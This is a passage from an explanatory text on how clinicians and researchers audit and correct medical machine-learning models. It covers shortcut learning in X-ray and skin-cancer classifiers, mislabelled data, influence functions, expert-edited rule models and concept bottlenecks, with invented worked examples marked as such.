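The clinicians expected patients with very low coma scores to be at high risk, but in one group they had died less often than expected. A low score normally means a patient barely responds to anything. But in the hospital's data, the lowest possible score was also used for patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness nobody could assess. In a later version of the data, 28% of patients with low scores and no tube died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

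The clinicians also expected patients with high blood oxygen to do well, but again these patients did worse than expected. The oxygen measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with a measurement had a breathing tube, and nearly all those without a measurement did not, so a value other than the average suggested that the patient had a tube. Among patients with high oxygen, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the oxygen value as a stand-in for the tube, which was not among its 17 features. Gennatas and colleagues note that researchers publish about 1,600 papers a year using this database, and most would have had no reason to suspect either fault.

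To use the ratings in the model, they made it costly to rely on disputed rules. In one version, training adds a penalty for each rule *k*:

$$\text{penalty}_k=\lambda\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

Here *cₖ* is the rule's weight, Δ*ₖ* is the gap between its two ranks, *sₖ* is the spread of the clinicians' answers, and λ sets how much their opinion counts. Suppose a rule ranks 10th by death rate and 40th by the clinicians' ratings. If their answers have a spread of 0.5, the penalty is 60λ per unit of weight. If they disagree more and the spread is 1, the penalty is only 30λ. A simpler version drops the rules with the largest gaps.

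Removing disputed rules made the model less accurate on patients from the original data, as one would expect, because their records had the same faults as the training data. Accuracy improved on two other sets, one with the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some measurements, and one with new patients from 2008 to 2012. The model also needed only about 400 training patients, instead of 800, to reach its best accuracy. But accuracy fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules for which the clinicians' ratings best matched the data. And when they trained and tested the model on the recoded data, using the clinicians' ratings gave no advantage.

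These results suggest that doctors' knowledge helps mainly when conditions change. However, the recoded data were a favourable test, because recoding is the kind of change that breaks a rule based on a recording quirk. The patients also all came from one hospital.

### Later tests of expert editing

Moving the model to another hospital is a more demanding test. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the same method to predict when children in intensive care could safely come off a ventilator. They trained the model at one children's hospital, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated its 46 rules.

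| Model | AUC, same hospital | AUC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Without the three most disputed rules | 0.814 | 0.799 |

The loss at the first hospital could be due to chance, but the gain at the second was statistically significant (0.007, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.013). Digitale and colleagues consider the differences unlikely to matter to patients. They tried seven ways of using the ratings and had no separate data for choosing between them, so the best result probably overstates the benefit slightly. The two hospitals belong to the same academic medical centre. Experts might help more at a hospital whose patients differed more, but this study did not show that.

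Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave experts more control over the model. It used heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, recorded every second, to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen up to three hours ahead. An algorithm extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest trained on intensive care patients in Guangzhou and cut them to 389. Three experts scored each rule for medical plausibility. The researchers dropped rules that were both implausible and inaccurate, and a panel of 15 experts changed the conditions in the remaining 180.

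The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most events and most of its alarms are right. The score rose from 0.52 before the experts' work to 0.56 after it. On American patients, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best-tuned version of the original random forest.

The experts' edits may not account for all of the improvement, because a program searched for the best new thresholds after they had revised the rules. The researchers would have needed to re-tune the unedited rules in the same way to isolate the experts' contribution. The final system also caught fewer events than the best-tuned random forest (1,045 of 2,529, compared with 1,109) and typically gave 20 minutes' warning instead of 40. It scored higher because it gave fewer false alarms. Some intensive care units would accept that trade-off, because staff who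 hear too many false alarms stop responding to them.

### Labels that mean something else

These checks cover only the model's inputs. A model also learns from labels, the recorded answers in its training data. If the labels are wrong, a faithful explanation of how the model uses its inputs can still look reasonable.

Some labels are wrong because, for example, a radiologist may have missed a tumour or a clerk may have entered the wrong code. Other labels are accurate but record something other than what the doctor wants to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked them by how much their treatment was likely to cost, as a measure of how much care they needed. Because the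 health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race, and a list of its most important features would probably have shown only ordinary features such as past illnesses and past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. A doctor could have suspected it earlier by asking exactly what the algorithm predicted.

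The models that doctors edited have labels of this kind too. The sepsis model learned which children received treatment, so it may have learned doctors' habits along with the signs of disease. Digitale and colleagues counted a child as not ready to come off the ventilator if clinicians hadn't tried to take the child off it, and they acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to try. Labels based on recorded strokes have a similar weakness. Gennatas and colleagues mention a data set in which colon cancer screening was strongly correlated with the risk of stroke, for no apparent medical reason. Perhaps people who go for screening are also more likely to see a doctor about a mild stroke and have it diagnosed.

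Wang, Gu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having experts review every suspected event. The experts could count an event with no recorded treatment if they thought the patient had needed treatment. In the Guangzhou data, about a quarter of the events had no recorded treatment. Counting such events stops the model from learning that untreated patients were well. But when early treatment kept a patient stable, the researchers still had to record no event.

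Timing can cause a further problem, which can look like a fault in the labels. Suppose a developer trains the ten-year stroke model on complete medical records, and one of the features is a referral to stroke rehabilitation. The model would do very well in testing but be useless for the 71-year-old, who would get such a referral only after a stroke. Explanations help here, because any doctor who saw the referral at the top of a list would recognize the mistake. Other cases are harder to spot. Nurses change a ventilator's settings when they are about to take a child off it, so a model could predict the removal from these preparations. Digitale and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict the child's status 12 hours later.

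### Choosing which records to re-read

Doctors cannot re-read thousands of records to look for wrong labels, so they need to know where to start. An influence function estimates how much each training case affected a particular prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a training case *z* and a new patient *t*,

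$$I(z,t)=-\nabla L(t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the model is about a case. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how changing each of the model's weights would change the loss on *z*, and ∇*L*(*t*) shows the same for the new patient. *H* describes how sharply the average loss over the training data curves as the weights change. If it curves sharply, a single case can't move the weights far, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other training cases. A positive *I* means that giving *z* more importance in training would make the model more wrong about the new patient.

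In an invented example, a model predicts heart failure only from the width of the heart on an X-ray. The model has one weight, 1.1, and *H* is 0.14. A patient whose heart is 1.5 standard deviations wider than average has heart failure, and the model gives her a probability of 84%. Her doctor wants to know which training cases lowered this probability.

| Training case | Heart width (standard deviations from average) | Recorded diagnosis | Model's probability of heart failure | Influence |
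|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | No heart failure | 90% | +3.1 |
| B | −1.0 | Heart failure | 25% | +1.3 |
| C | +0.5 | No heart failure | 63% | +0.5 |
| D | +2.0 | Heart failure | 90% | −0.3 |

The doctor would re-read case A first. The record might show that another hospital diagnosed heart failure a week later, which would make the label wrong. Or the patient might be an athlete with a large, healthy heart, in which case the label is right and the case should stay in the training data. The doctor can use the formula only to choose which record to open. With 1,000 training cases, deleting case A would raise the new patient's probability by about a quarter of a percentage point, so correcting one label rarely matters much. Re-reading is worthwhile if it uncovers a mistake that affects many records.

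To search for wrong labels in general, Koh and Liang measured each case's influence on the model's loss for that same case. They reversed 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, and found that checking emails from most to least influential uncovered the reversed labels faster than checking them at random. Doctors' mistakes are less random, so they are harder to find. The formula also assumes that training has settled into a stable best fit, which is reasonable for a small model like the one in the example but often not for a large neural network.

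Another method, confident learning, finds suspect labels using only predicted probabilities, without an explanation of the model. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced it in *Confident Learning*. They train the model on part of the data and have it predict the rest, then repeat this with different parts until every case has a prediction from a version not trained on that case. They then average the predicted probability of heart failure across the cases labelled as heart failure. If the probability for a case labelled "no heart failure" reaches that average, its label is suspect. They check the heart failure labels in the same way, using the average probability of no heart failure among the cases labelled "no heart failure".

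Suppose that both averages are 61% and that the predictions are about the same as in the table. Confident learning would then flag cases A, B and C, the same three as the influence function, but it would flag case C only because a heart slightly wider than average raises the model's predicted probability to just above 61%. For a hospital that only wants to clean its data, confident learning is easier to use and works with any model that gives probabilities. Influence functions are more useful to a doctor who wants to know where a strange prediction came from.

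Both methods look for labels that differ from the model's predictions, so neither can find an error that the model has learned. If a hospital consistently recorded cost instead of need, or recorded patients who survived after intensive care as low risk, the labels would match the predictions. Only someone who knows how the hospital works is likely to notice such an error.

### When the doctor is wrong

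A curve that surprises a doctor can also be true. In the intensive care study, clinicians overestimated the risk of death for patients over 80 who had no other serious problems. They underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood, although earlier research had linked both to mortality. Discarding every rule that surprised them would have removed some accurate ones, which may partly explain why accuracy fell when only 53 rules were left.

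The pneumonia data also show that experts' choices can make a model worse. In the 1990s, medical experts divided age and other measurements into ranges that seemed clinically meaningful, such as 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues trained their GAM on these ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its advantage over logistic regression.

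Averaging many experts' opinions does not correct a mistake they share. In the ventilator study, the most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians rated their chances of coming off it within the next 12 hours as good, but no child in the training data who fit the rule had done so. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the question misled the clinicians into imagining children whom a doctor had already judged ready. But the training data were misleading too, since the success rate for children who fit the rule was 20% among later patients at that hospital and 40% at the other hospital.

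Doctors can also find a reason for almost any curve, even if the reason is wrong. In the sepsis model, risk was lowest for children who took about five breaths a minute fewer than normal for their age. The team accepted this because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the textbook range suggests. That explanation may be correct, but the patients were children. In another model, risk dropped after the age of 100, which might be because there were too few patients or because people who live that long are unusually robust. The team flattened the curve there without knowing which, because they thought wrongly denying care to a very old person would be the worse mistake.

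Before changing a surprising curve, a doctor can ask how many patients it is based on and whether it reappears when the model is trained on different patients. A curve that reappears is probably not due to chance, but it may still reflect how the hospital treats patients or records their data. The asthma pattern would have passed both checks at any hospital that sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

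A hospital should delete the pattern if it uses the model to decide whom to admit, because those decisions would change the care that made the pattern true. It should keep the pattern if it uses the model to estimate how many of its pneumonia patients will die next winter, assuming their care stays the same.

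## Doctors finding and correcting shortcuts in medical image models

Doctors could delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model because asthma had its own column in the data and its own graph. An image network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel represents a portable scanner or a metal marker. The network can still learn to detect these things from combinations of pixels, so it can use a shortcut that would not appear in a list of input features.

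Training changes a network's weights in whatever way reduces its errors. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the image. The mark is sharp and always looks the same, while early pneumonia is a faint shadow that varies from patient to patient, so the network can easily reduce its errors by detecting the mark. This shortcut also raises the test score, as with the patient ID numbers that predicted a diagnosis, because developers usually take test images at random from the same collection.

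### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the other two.

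They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and tested it on new patients.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either half because AUC compares random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A network can get all of these pairs right by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the X-ray and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.861.

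To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
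| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from the same two hospitals. It did no better on patients from Indiana and may have done worse. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in every row except the first.

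The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps showed that it used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would not hide the hospital. The maps describe the network that identified hospitals, so they show what information the X-rays contain but not what the pneumonia network used.

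Using images from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). When the researchers inspected the images by hand, they found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Someone working in the radiology department might have told them this at the start.

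### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a collection, with positive images from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and negative images from the NIH. They built a second collection from hospitals in a single region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

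A later version of the study appears in a dissertation by DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, which gives these results:

| Training images | AUC, new images from the same collection | AUC, the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Online sources and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network in the first row lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs also did much worse on the other collection. The Spanish collection was no less prone to shortcuts, perhaps because its negative images came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, at different times.

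The researchers could tell from the drop that something was wrong without explaining the networks, but they used two kinds of explanation to find out what. Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative model, which produces images, to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but it also added or removed letters and altered the brightness of the borders.

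Neither result proves that the COVID-19 networks relied on the letters, so the researchers edited the X-rays. They swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, which rarely had such a large effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds several hundred times, but the probability was still below 1%, so this change alone would not have altered the diagnosis.

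The explanations were most useful for deciding what to edit, but they also raised doubts about the results on the other collection. In both collections, the positive patients were positioned differently from the negative ones, and more of them were men. The network could therefore have used position and sex as shortcuts in both, and 0.76 may overstate its ability to recognise COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation may not be enough to expose a bad model and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The case for explanations is good, but a heat map alone would have been weak evidence. Several earlier teams had also published heat maps, for one to three X-rays each, and reported no shortcuts.

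### Asking dermatologists what changed

Heat maps work best when a shortcut is in one place, such as a letter in a corner. They help less with photographs of moles, where colour, texture and lighting overlap. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore had a generative model redraw photographs and asked dermatologists what had changed, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The final version of the study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

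They examined five AI systems that classify moles and similar growths as melanoma or harmless. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm is an academic system, and a later version of it had approval for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic system, and the fifth is a smaller copy of the system that won a 2020 competition.

For each system *f*, the researchers trained a generator *G* that takes a photograph *x* and a target output *c* and produces a new photograph. The generator had to satisfy two conditions:

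$$f(G(x,c))\approx c\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\bigl(G(x,c),\,f(x)\bigr)\approx x$$

The left condition requires the system's output for the new photograph to be close to the target. The right one requires the generator to be able to turn the new photograph back into the original, which discourages needless changes. Another network checked that the results looked like real photographs. In the earlier form of this method, that network compared each new photograph with real ones that had received the same output. If photographs of melanomas often contained a ruler, the generator might have added rulers even if they did not affect the system's output. The researchers removed this comparison so that the generator had a reason to change only what affected the output.

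The generator made a "benign" version and a "malignant" version of each real photograph. The dermatologists compared these with each other rather than with the original, because any change the generator made to every image, such as a slight blur, would appear in both versions.

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws, leaving 192 photographs, about half taken through a magnifying instrument. They then looked at the pairs in random order, without knowing which system a pair came from or which image was the malignant version. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences, using their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add to it.

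| What differed | Effect on the systems' output | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on magnified images | Yes |
| More colours in the growth | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the growth | Towards melanoma, mainly in the competition system | Yes |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma | Not an established sign |
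| Pinker image | Towards harmless in DeepDerm, towards melanoma in Scanoma | Not an established sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the system | Not an established sign |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards harmless in magnified images | Not an established sign |
| Visible grooves in surrounding skin | Towards harmless in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |

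Some of the unestablished signs may carry real information. Brown spots can come from sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the growth is. But a pink tint probably comes from the camera or the lighting. The researchers tested the effect of colour by changing it in all 20,260 of their magnified photographs, and the outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists' answers had implied. They could not check most of the other findings this way, because no reliable tool can add hair or skin grooves without changing anything else.

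The most worrying finding is that all five systems were sensitive to darker surrounding skin, especially the competition system, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images cannot show whether the systems responded to skin tone or to dim lighting. Either response could harm patients with dark skin, since many cameras reproduce dark skin poorly.

The audit also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless growth as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked visible grooves. In another case, dark colour and an irregular pigment pattern misled it, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, but other systems were more accurate, so a system that shares doctors' views of what looks dangerous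 is not necessarily the best at finding melanoma.

The work took a lot of time. A set of 20 pairs took about 30 minutes, so 192 pairs for each of five systems would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, plus the time spent rejecting flawed images. Training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor, and the study needed ten. This is practical for a company or regulator checking a product that thousands of people will use, but probably not for a hospital checking every update.

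### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues cannot say how many shortcuts their audit of the five systems missed, because they did not plant any themselves. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested other kinds of explanation using planted shortcuts, with discouraging results.

The researchers give the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The researchers created networks that relied on similar shortcuts, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

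The researchers then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many moved into the tagged class. If more than 85% did, they called the network spurious. They called a network normal if none of the three signals moved more than 10% of images into any class.

This gave them three ways to test an explanation. They could show a spurious network an image with the tag and check whether the explanation pointed to the tag. They could also compare the explanations from the spurious and normal networks for an image without the tag. If they look the same, an engineer who has only ordinary images will see nothing wrong. Finally, they could show a normal network an image with the tag and check whether the explanation wrongly suggested that the network relied on it.

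The researchers tested influence functions, four kinds of heat map, and TCAV, a method based on concepts that the user supplies. When the researchers knew what to look for, the heat maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were worse at detecting the blur. With ordinary images, no method reliably distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones. The heat maps also tended to highlight a tag that the network did not use.

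Explanations mostly failed to help people detect shortcuts in a study of about 200 participants, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants decided whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Some saw heat maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and others saw only the network's predictions. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Only TCAV helped people detect the problem, and only when they had been warned and the shortcut was visible. The participants were not doctors, but the clinicians who saw heat maps of bones from a model biased by age did not do much better.

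Only someone who already suspects the tag has a reason to choose images that contain it, look at the explanation for the class it predicts, or supply it as a concept. In the COVID-19 study, shortcuts were easier to find with heat maps than in the engineer's case, because letters and shoulders were visible in ordinary X-rays from both groups and earlier work, including that of Zech and colleagues, had already warned about markers.

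Generated images have an advantage over heat maps because a generator can add a tag to an image to change the model's output, while a heat map can only highlight a tag that is already there. This may be why the dermatologists could list differences that nobody had asked them about. A generator could still miss a shortcut that was rare in its own training images, and a dermatologist may not notice a subtle change or be able to name it. A fairer comparison would be to plant a tag or a blur in a skin cancer model and run the full audit with dermatologists who didn't know about it.

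*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the negative result. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can expose an unknown shortcut, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both conclusions could be true if explanations of normal and spurious networks differ in ways that a program can measure but a person would not notice. The engineer would then need both a program to compare the explanations and a network known to be sound.

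### Training on an expert's corrections

Once a doctor has found a shortcut, the developers have to get rid of it. They cannot delete a term, as with a GAM, because a network's use of the mark may be spread over thousands of weights. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead change what the network is trained to do. An expert marks the parts of each image that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

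$$\text{loss}=-\sum_n\log p_n(y_n)+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_n(k)\right)^2$$

Here *pₙ*(*k*) is the probability that the network assigns to diagnosis *k* for image *n*, and *yₙ* is the correct diagnosis. The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second, *xₙ<sub>d</sub>* is the value of pixel *d*, and *Aₙ<sub>d</sub>* is 1 if the expert marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's probabilities would shift if the pixel changed slightly. The number λ sets how much the expert's marks count. A further term, omitted here, keeps the network's weights small.

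In an invented example, every training X-ray with pneumonia has both a lung shadow and a mark in the corner, and every other X-ray has neither. These two models fit the data equally well:

| Model | Log-odds of pneumonia | Shadow and mark | Neither | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 + 2 × shadow + 3 × mark | 92% | 8% | 38% |
| B | −2.5 + 5 × shadow | 92% | 8% | 92% |

Ordinary training does not strongly favour model B, although model A would miss pneumonia in a patient whose X-ray had no mark. If the expert marks the corner as irrelevant, model A's penalty is about 6.5λ per image and model B's is zero, so training then favours model B.

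Ross and colleagues report that on several data sets their models did much better than ordinary ones when conditions changed between training and testing. As with the asthma term, developers cannot tell from an ordinary accuracy test whether the correction worked, so they need to test the model on images without the shortcut.

The method works better on a mark in a corner than on some of the shortcuts in the skin cancer systems. A dermatologist can't draw a line around a pink tint, because it affects the growth as well as the skin around it. The penalty also applies only to the network's response to small changes in the pixels. A network might respond strongly to the presence of a mark but not to a slight change in its brightness, in which case the penalty would be small.

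A network may also replace one shortcut with another. DeGrave retrained the COVID-19 networks on only the central 75% of each X-ray, which removed most of the letters, but the networks did no better on the other collection. He suspects they switched to other differences, such as how large the lungs appear or how bright the image is overall.

One response is to repeat the correction, so that an expert can find a replacement shortcut in a later round. In a procedure that Schramowski and colleagues described in 2020, the expert sees a prediction with its explanation and corrects the explanation, and the model is then retrained with the correction. The expert reviews only selected images, which saves time. Marking 5,000 X-rays would take a doctor 125 hours if each took as long as comparing a pair of skin images, about a minute and a half. But the expert can correct only what the explanation reveals,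 so the results of Adebayo and colleagues apply here too. If the heat maps look normal, the expert will approve them and the shortcut will remain.

Ross and colleagues also offer a version that does not require an expert to mark anything in advance. It trains several models in turn and penalises each new one for relying on what the previous ones used, so that they make their decisions in different ways. A doctor can then compare the models and choose the one that relies on the most sensible features. This may be more promising for unknown shortcuts, because a doctor who sees one model relying on the lungs and another on the corners of the image has a reason to ask why the corners are predictive.

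### Concepts that a doctor can overwrite

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, allow a doctor to correct a single prediction. The diagnosis comes from a simple model that, as DeGrave explains, uses only the network's estimates of named concepts. Suppose the calculation for heart failure is

$$\text{log-odds}=-3+2.5\times\text{enlarged heart}+3\times\text{fluid in the lungs}$$

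and the network gives an X-ray 0.9 for an enlarged heart and 0.1 for fluid. The log-odds are −0.45, a probability of 39%. The doctor can see fluid at the base of both lungs and changes 0.1 to 1. The log-odds rise to 2.25 and the probability to 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

Correcting a concept score takes seconds and requires no retraining. The score is also easier to check than a heat map, because a radiologist can compare "fluid in the lungs: 0.1" with the image. However, the correction changes only one patient's prediction, and the network will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images, which takes far more expert time than labelling the diagnosis alone.

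The concepts can also carry information their names do not suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose developers train both parts of the model together, and patients X-rayed with a portable machine have heart failure more often. The network could reduce its errors by giving enlarged hearts a score of 0.95 on portable X-rays and 0.80 on others. A doctor would read both scores as "probably enlarged", but the second part of the model could use the difference to identify the machine and predict heart failure from it, a shortcut the bottleneck was supposed to prevent.

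Leakage also makes the effect of overwriting a value less predictable. When the doctor replaces 0.80 with 1, the model may process the new value partly as a sign of a portable machine and raise its risk estimate too far. Developers can reduce leakage by training the two parts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. The model may then be less accurate, because the list of concepts rarely includes everything in an image that is relevant to the diagnosis. These changes also don't help if the network recognises a concept by a shortcut, for example by outputting "enlarged heart" whenever it detects a portable machine.

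In 2024, DeGrave wrote that he had not seen concept bottleneck models in clinical use. He also decided against using TCAV in his audits because of doubts about its assumption that a network represents each concept as a single direction. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues tested dermatologists with an AI that named familiar concepts, but they measured how the explanations affected diagnoses, not whether dermatologists could correct the AI. Digitale and colleagues and Wang, Gu and colleagues recently tested expert editing on tables and bedside measurements. The gains were small even though each rule already had a readable form.

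### Correcting the data

Collecting better images produced the clearest improvement in the COVID-19 study. DeGrave and his co-workers built a third collection in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish collection.

| Spanish training images | AUC on X-rays from online sources and the NIH |
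|---|---|
| Positive and negative from different hospitals and periods | 0.70 |
| Positive and negative from the same hospitals and period | 0.80 |

The heat maps for the new network concentrated more on the lungs, though they still highlighted some suspicious regions. Doctors can help with this kind of correction without reading heat maps, by telling developers which machines a hospital uses and which patients get which kind of X-ray.

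Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each detective finds only the kind of shortcut it was built for, so a collection that passes may still contain shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

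Shortcuts were still a problem in 2025, when *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named them as a major reason why so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use. It warns that more data does not necessarily help. Its free program, AutoQC, summarises a large collection of X-rays and picks out a smaller set for people to check by hand, which uses radiologists' time better than checking images at random.

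Some shortcuts would remain even in a carefully matched collection. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Such a network would do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but would miss newly arrived emergency patients who have no tube yet. A radiologist who knows this can ask the developers to train and test the network on X-rays taken before treatment.

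## Finding new patterns by explaining a trained model

The brown spots that influenced some of the skin cancer systems might be an artifact of the photographs or a real sign of sun damage. Doctors who audit a model search its explanations for artifacts, while researchers can search the same explanations for real patterns that nobody has described.

Researchers usually work in four steps. First, they train a model and check that it predicts an outcome better than the known factors do. Second, they explain how the model makes its predictions. Third, they turn the explanation into a hypothesis that doesn't mention the model, such as "tumours that touch fat are more dangerous". Finally, they test the hypothesis without the model.

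The accuracy check indicates whether explaining the model is likely to reveal anything new. If a model predicts strokes from photographs of the retina no better than age and blood pressure do, explaining it will probably lead back to those two factors. But a poor result does not rule out a new pattern, which may be too complicated for the model to learn, as Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*.

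Explainable AI's contribution has to come between training a model and testing a hypothesis, when people work out what the model has learned, because the training and testing do not require it.

### A relation between two descriptions of a knot

Davies and colleagues, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, used this procedure in pure mathematics. Unlike medical records, mathematical data contain no recording errors and no outcomes influenced by a doctor's treatment.

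In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. Some come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, a non-Euclidean geometry that gives the space around most knots a definite shape and volume. The researchers suspected that the geometric invariants could predict the signature, although nobody knew of a connection.

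They generated about 2.7 million knots by computer and trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline, and it was never wrong by more than 2. The invariants and the signature were clearly related, but the relation was hidden in the network's weights.

To find out which inputs mattered, they calculated a score for each one:

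$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is about a knot, and 𝒳 is the set of knots. The score is how much the loss would change, on average, if input *i* changed slightly. Three inputs stood out, and they still did when the researchers retrained the network ten times. A new network that received only these three inputs did about as well as the original, which is better evidence that they mattered than the scores alone.

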